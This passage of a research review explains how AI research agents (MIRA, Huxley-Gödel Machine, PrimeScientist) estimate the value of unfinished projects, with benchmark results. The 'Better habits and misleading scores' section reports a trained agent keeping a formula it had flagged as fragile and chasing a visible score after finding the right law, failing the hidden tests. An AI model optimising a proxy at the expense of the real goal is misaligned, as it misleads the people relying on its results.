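3. The decision-maker, another copy of the model, reads only the summary. It either ends the project or writes a work order, which states an objective, an approach and a test of success.
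4. A fresh executor, with no memory of earlier rounds, carries out the work order. It may write code and run many experiments before it saves its results and a handover note in the repository.

Every round therefore begins with a handover. A laser builder who took over a project from its files lacked the unwritten knowledge of the people who had left. MIRA's executors lose much less in a handover because each is a copy of the same model, with the same skills.

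This division of labour helps even without any training. On 30 difficult proof problems, GPT-5.5 working alone earned 67.1% of the marks on average. Inside MIRA, the same model earned full marks on every problem in each of three trials. Much of the difference came from working longer, since most of it disappeared when the researchers made GPT-5.5 continue until it had written as much text as MIRA. A gap remained on four problems, where MIRA was more likely to go back to earlier evidence and try another approach. Measuring the effect of learned values therefore requires comparing a trained MIRA with an untrained one.

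### The value that MIRA estimates

MIRA's value is V^π for a fixed budget, with the curator's summary o in place of the full research state s:

V^π(o) = E[G | the summary is o, and π continues]

If the curator overlooks an important result, neither the decision-maker nor the value function can use it. The continuation policy π includes the decision-maker, and the average also depends on the curator and executor that work with it.

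This value can be well below the optimal one. Suppose a project's best formula so far has a quality of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect continuation might add 0.4, but if MIRA usually adds 0.1 in the remaining rounds, the project's value is 0.1.

Here are the best-so-far rewards for a project that starts at 0.20 and lasts four rounds:

| Round | Quality reached | Best so far | Reward | Return from this round on |
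|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The rewards telescope, which means that the intermediate values cancel when one adds them up:

G = (best quality at the end) − (best quality before this round)

Round 3 earned nothing, but the state before it has a label of 0.20 because the project still had that much to gain. A value function trained on such labels can learn that a failed experiment sometimes leaves a project promising. Because the return can't exceed 1, a few enormous successes can't dominate the average the way they do with citations.

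These labels measure quality with a proxy that the agent can see during the project. A separate final test, called the gold evaluation, stays hidden until the agent submits its product. The experiments used four kinds of research task:

- **Symbolic regression:** find a formula that fits scientific data.
- **Physics discovery:** choose experiments in a simulated world and work out its laws of motion.
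- **Causal discovery:** work out which variables directly affect which others.
- **Network design:** improve a small neural network that trains on an ordinary processor.

Each task has its own proxy for quality. In causal discovery, for example, the agent draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and the proxy is the share of an empty graph's errors that the agent has eliminated.

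### How well it forecasts

MIRA's value function, called the critic, is a language model with 27 billion parameters. It reads the same summary as the decision-maker, followed by a multiple-choice question about how much more the best quality will rise. The eleven answers run from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The forecast is the average of these answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives 50% to 0.1, 30% to 0.2 and 20% to 0.5, the forecast is 0.21.

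Training compares these probabilities with the project's actual later gain. If a project went on to gain 0.23, the target puts 70% on 0.2 and 30% on 0.3, so that its average is 0.23.

Samanta and colleagues tested five critic designs on projects whose tasks the critics had not seen. The multiple-choice critic that made one forecast per decision had the lowest error. Its root mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.110 lower than that of a similar critic that made a new forecast at every token (a word or piece of a word) of the decision-maker's response. This suggests that just before a decision is a good time to value a project.

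Training also carried over between fields. Critics trained first on projects from the other three kinds of task, and then on five example projects from the new kind, had an error 0.053 lower than critics trained on those five alone. So unfinished projects in different fields seem to share some signs of promise, at least when the same agent does all the work.

Part of this skill may come from two numbers the critic is given in the question, the best quality so far and the number of rounds left. A project with one round left, for example, usually has little to gain. The study compared critics with one another, but not with a forecast based on those two numbers alone.

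### What the decision-maker learns

MIRA-AC is the version that learns to make better decisions. One network does both jobs, forecasting the remaining return and writing the work orders. Training adjusts the decisions according to roughly this difference, known as the advantage:

advantage ≈ (what the project gained from this decision on) − (what the critic forecast)

If the critic forecast a gain of 0.20 and the project gained 0.30, the advantage is +0.10 and training makes similar work orders more likely. If the project gained only 0.05, the advantage is −0.15 and training makes them less likely.

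Sutskever wanted a value function so that an agent could learn that a direction was unpromising long before the work ended. MIRA-AC instead waits for each project to finish, and its settings put at least 95% of the weight on the actual gain and the rest on later forecasts. The critic mainly helps to separate good decisions from good starting positions. It does not compare possible work orders before the agent chooses one, whereas AlphaGo's value network judged the positions that candidate moves would lead to.

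Waiting for the result is reasonable when projects are short. Samanta and colleagues haven't tested projects in which a single investigation lasts hours or days.

The table gives their results on the hidden final tests. Each column is out of 100. The network-design column counts wins against untrained MIRA, so 50 would mean no difference:

| Training | Symbolic regression | Physics discovery | Network design | Causal discovery |
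|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 8 | – | 76 |
| Separate critic, forecasts at every token | 55 | 6 | 49 | 63 |
| Separate critic, one plain number per decision | 50 | 6 | 46 | 84 |
| Separate critic, one multiple-choice forecast per decision | 59 | 8 | 53 | 76 |
| MIRA-AC, trained on that kind of task | 60 | 10 | 58 | 48 |
| MIRA-AC, decisions trained on the first three kinds together | 63 | 10 | 55 | 84 |

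The version in the last row did better than untrained MIRA on all four kinds of task, but by uncertain amounts. If the 100 results in each column were independent, the rise from 50 to 63 would be just under two standard errors, the rise from 76 to 84 about one and a half, and the other two gains one or less. A real improvement is more likely because all four scores rose, but each row describes only one training run.

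The fall from 76 to 48 on causal discovery is more than four standard errors and is the clearest difference between trained and untrained MIRA in the table. A misleading proxy probably didn't cause this, because here the proxy and the final test both compare the agent's graph with the same hidden graph. The proxy gives partial credit, while the final test requires the whole graph to be right. But MIRA-AC also fell, to 56, when the researchers rewarded it only for solving the task.

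Agents with a separate multiple-choice critic solved 76 under the proxy reward and 82 under the all-or-nothing reward. Using one network as both decision-maker and critic may therefore have caused the trouble. But MIRA-AC also starts its decision-maker from a trained critic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Many of the failures were probably near misses, since the average graph still had 91% fewer errors than the empty graph, compared with 97% fewer for untrained MIRA.

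The version that reached 84 on causal discovery was not trained to make decisions on those tasks, which is evidence that a habit of choosing good investigations can transfer between fields. The field wasn't wholly new to the network, though, because it had first trained as a critic on causal-discovery projects. The final tests in symbolic regression, physics and causal discovery also reused the training tasks, with new attempts at each, so they don't show how well the agent would do on new problems of the same kind.

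### Better habits and misleading scores

To see what training had changed, Samanta and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare 400 pairs of projects with the agents' identities hidden. The share of projects that included a test to distinguish competing ideas rose from 16.8% to 28.0%. The share that got stuck trying minor variants of an unproductive idea fell from 33.5% to 18.8%. These figures are based on a language model's judgements, and they don't prove that these changes caused the better results.

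The same habits could also lower the score when the proxy differed from the final test. In one task on chemical reactions, the trained agent found a formula that reduced the error on the visible data by a factor of 1,133. The formula contained a constant taken from the largest value in those data, and the decision-maker had noted in a work order that this might make it fail on other data. The decision-maker kept the formula anyway, and it scored 0 on the hidden test, while the untrained agent's simpler formula scored 0.9998.

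In a physics task, the trained agent's executor appeared to find the correct force law early on. The decision-maker then used the remaining experiments to raise a visible score, and the final result was 0.00085. The untrained agent scored 1 on the same task. Forecasting the proxy accurately would not have prevented either mistake, since in both cases the agent was improving the measure its training rewarded.

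### The executor never changes

Samanta and colleagues tested the critic with only one executor, a model whose parameters stayed fixed in all the experiments on learning. They acknowledge that a better executor might change which research decisions are valuable, and they suggest training with several kinds of executor next. The results show that an agent can learn to value projects that it will continue itself, but not whether those values would help anyone else.

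The critic might adapt somewhat. Its summary includes the results of earlier work orders, which are evidence of how capable the executor is, much as V0 used a solver's record. But the critic learned from only one executor, so it could not learn what a different record would imply.

Even with one executor, an unfinished project's value changes as the decision-maker improves, because the decision-maker affects how the project continues. A critic trained once on the untrained agent's projects would therefore become out of date. In the main training run, the researchers updated the critic 90 times and the decision-maker 49 times.

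A test with a different executor would be fairly simple, because a repository is easy to copy. Researchers could save many projects halfway through, have a stronger model continue each one several times, and compare the gains with the critic's forecasts. Suppose the critic forecasts 0.10 for project A and 0.20 for project B. If the stronger model gains 0.30 on A and 0.40 on B, the forecasts are too low but still rank the projects correctly, which is a level shift. If it gains 0.40 on A and 0.25 on B, that is a rank reversal, and the critic would have picked the wrong project for the stronger model.

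### Valuing an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that write software. Each agent is a program built around a language model and can edit its own code to produce a new version. Repeated editing creates a family tree of agents. Because the budget is limited, the system has to choose which agent should produce the next version.

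Rivals such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on how well each agent does on coding tests now. But an agent with a modest score may be good at improving itself, while one with a high score may produce no better versions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore aims to value an agent by the best result its family will eventually produce:

value of agent a = E[highest final score among a and its descendants, if π continues]

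Here π is the rule that chooses which agents to modify and test. The agent is the unfinished project, but it also does much of the work of continuing it, since it writes its own successors. Its value therefore depends on who does the work.

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected success. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew these values exactly could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the final agent counts, that the tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses none of the budget, and that every modification uses the same amount of it. The 2025 preprint of *Huxley-Gödel Machine* adds the assumption that the budget is finite and known. Under these assumptions, the family's value is the standard reinforcement learning measure of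 the worth of taking an action and then continuing under π.

In practice the system has to estimate the value. It pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants:

estimate = (tests they have passed) / (tests they have taken)

Suppose two agents each have two children:

| Agent | Own tests passed | First child | Second child | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 15/30 = 50% |
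| B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18/30 = 60% |

A system that used only current scores would prefer A to B. The pooled estimate favours B, whose children have improved on it.

The estimate is an average, but the value depends on the best descendant. The system reduces this mismatch by giving more tests to agents that do well. If B's second child takes 30 more tests and passes 24, B's family has passed 42 of 60, and its estimate rises to 70%, which is closer to the child's own 80%.

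For each family, the system draws a random success rate that is plausible given the results so far, and it modifies the agent whose family gets the highest draw. The draws vary widely for families with few results, so these families can be chosen even when their estimates are low. As the budget runs out, the draws vary less and the system concentrates on the families with the best records.

### Does the estimate predict improvement?

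Wang and colleagues checked how closely each system's estimates followed the best score that any of an agent's descendants later reached. They used two sets of coding problems, a 60-task selection from SWE-bench Verified and another set called Polyglot. The weighted correlations give more influence to estimates based on more tests:

| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
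|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures are 0.78 and 0.63, against 0.27 to 0.44 for the rivals. The advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller without the weights. But on both sets, current scores are poor predictors of which agents will have good descendants.

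A family's pooled results include its best descendant, which would make a high correlation almost automatic. For this check, the researchers therefore left out the agent's own results and the whole branch that contained its best descendant, so they had to predict the best branch from the other branches.

This is a fair way to avoid circularity, but the estimate then uses information that the rivals' scores didn't include. An agent's other branches exist only after the system has modified it more than once. For a new agent with no descendants, the pooled estimate is just its own score, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine can't evaluate it any better than its rivals can. A research funder would face the same difficulty with a new project with no follow-up work.

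The system's growth rule allows only about 55 agents after 800 tests, and these also provide less evidence than 55 independent cases would. If one descendant is the best in several overlapping families, it sets the target for all of their ancestors, so those targets aren't independent. Similarly, 200 snapshots of one research project share a single outcome.

The systems with better estimates also produced better agents. All three started with an agent that solved 40% of the 60 selected SWE-bench tasks, and each could use 800 test runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50% for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which ran into repeated errors partway through. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks. On Polyglot, the three started at 20.3% and reached 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, respectively.

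The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, and about a seventh on Polyglot. Part of this saving came from running modifications and tests at the same time, so it isn't all due to better estimates of value.

In a larger run, Wang and colleagues developed an agent with GPT-5 mini and then replaced that model with the stronger GPT-5. The agent solved 48.8% of coding tasks it hadn't seen, about the same as the best human-designed agent on the public ranking, at 48.3%. Good agent code can therefore still work well with a different language model. But because the test used a finished agent, it doesn't show that the same ancestor would have been the most promising one to develop if GPT-5 had run the agents from the start.

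### Planning and doing from one budget

Working out what a project is worth, or what to try next, also uses resources. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats this use of resources as part of the problem. Its system, PrimeScientist, has a single token budget for both writing research plans and carrying them out.

The plans form a tree. If PrimeScientist selects a plan it hasn't tested, a coding agent implements it, runs the experiments and reports the results. If it selects a plan it has already tested, a second agent studies what happened and writes up to three new plans based on it. The choice of plan therefore also determines whether the next tokens go to writing new plans or testing an existing one.

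The value Q of a branch is the average score of the tested plans in it, apart from those that did so badly that the system dropped them. The chance of selecting a branch is proportional to

Q^α, where α = 1 / (share of the budget left), up to a maximum of 10

Suppose two branches have values of 0.6 and 0.4:

| Budget left | α | Chance of selecting the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% |
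| 50% | 2 | 69% |
| 20% | 5 | 88% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 98% |

Early on, PrimeScientist often works on the branch that looks worse, because what it learns there can still affect many later choices. Near the end, it almost always picks the branch that looks better. The branches' scores are the same in every row, so the budget alone changes what the system is likely to do next.

Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, which repeatedly edits one program and keeps the changes that help. On 12 tasks in which the agents had to rediscover known findings about AI, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 on average with 13.3 attempts per task, and AutoResearch scored 0.702 with 27. Without the task on which their scores differed most, PrimeScientist averaged 0.753 and AutoResearch 0.727.

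On eight programming tasks, PrimeScientist averaged 0.482 and AutoResearch averaged 0.443. AutoResearch scored zero on one task, and the two systems' averages on the other seven were almost identical. Each system won two of the four data-science competitions.

The main benefit was therefore that PrimeScientist got similar or somewhat better results with fewer attempts. In the researchers' breakdown of token use, planning took 38% and execution 62%, so PrimeScientist made fewer attempts partly because it had fewer tokens left for them. Making fewer attempts therefore didn't save tokens overall, but halving the number would save a lot of time if each attempt took a week in a laboratory.

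Planning can also take too large a share of a small budget. One programming task involved speeding up a data store, and the researchers ran it with four budgets:

| Token budget | PrimeScientist | AutoResearch |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 500,000 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 750,000 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Writing one set of new plans takes 100,000 to 300,000 tokens, so a single planning session could use up the smallest budget. A continuation policy that is better with a large budget may be worse with a small one. The two other tasks that the researchers tested this way didn't show such a clear change.

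To isolate the selection rule, they kept everything else the same and changed only how the system picked plans. On eight tasks, the budget-sensitive rule averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always choosing the best branch and 0.546 for choosing at random. In a second test on six tasks, they compared it with rules that kept α constant:

| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| α rises as the budget falls | 0.537 |
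| α = 0 (random choice) | 0.502 |
| α = 3 | 0.452 |
| α = 10 | 0.507 |

The budget-sensitive rule did best in both tests. Oddly, a moderate α of 3 did worse than both extremes. The constant rules had only two runs per task, so chance may explain much of the difference between them, and perhaps some of the budget-sensitive rule's lead.

### What the three systems hold fixed

MIRA, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and PrimeScientist can estimate the value of unfinished work partly because their designers settled four things in advance:

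| | MIRA | Huxley-Gödel Machine | PrimeScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | One executor that never learns | Agents that rewrite their code but keep the same language models | One coding agent |
| Budget | Up to 20 rounds | 800 or 8,000 test runs | 1 or 1.5 million tokens |
| Measure of success | A score chosen before training | Share of coding tasks solved | Each task's benchmark score |
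| Ability to rerun | New attempts at the same tasks | Tests that reset after each use | Plans that can run again from saved files |

The members of a real research group usually change over time, and they learn as they work. The group's budget often depends on its early results. If PrimeScientist had used 80% of its budget, α would be 5 and it would mostly be developing its best branch. If a funder then doubled the original budget, 60% of the new total would remain and α should be about 1.7. The system could start exploring again, but it would have narrowed its search too soon. A better plan would have allowed from the start for the chance of more money, but none of the three systems has to make such a plan.

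The measure of success can also change during a project, as it did for Buzzard's group when Anthropic completed a proof first. After such a change, every value MIRA's critic had learned would refer to the old measure. Even with a fixed measure, Samanta and colleagues say they don't know how closely a proxy has to match the final test for training on it to help.

The ability to repeat an attempt matters most for the labels. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can give an agent the same test twice and assume that the first attempt doesn't affect the second. A chemist who repeats an experiment already knows the first result and may have used up the sample.

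MIRA also requires each project to have clear breaks between investigations, when the agent can summarize the evidence and forecast what is left to gain. In many laboratories, investigations overlap, and a result from one may change the direction of another. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether their method would work there.
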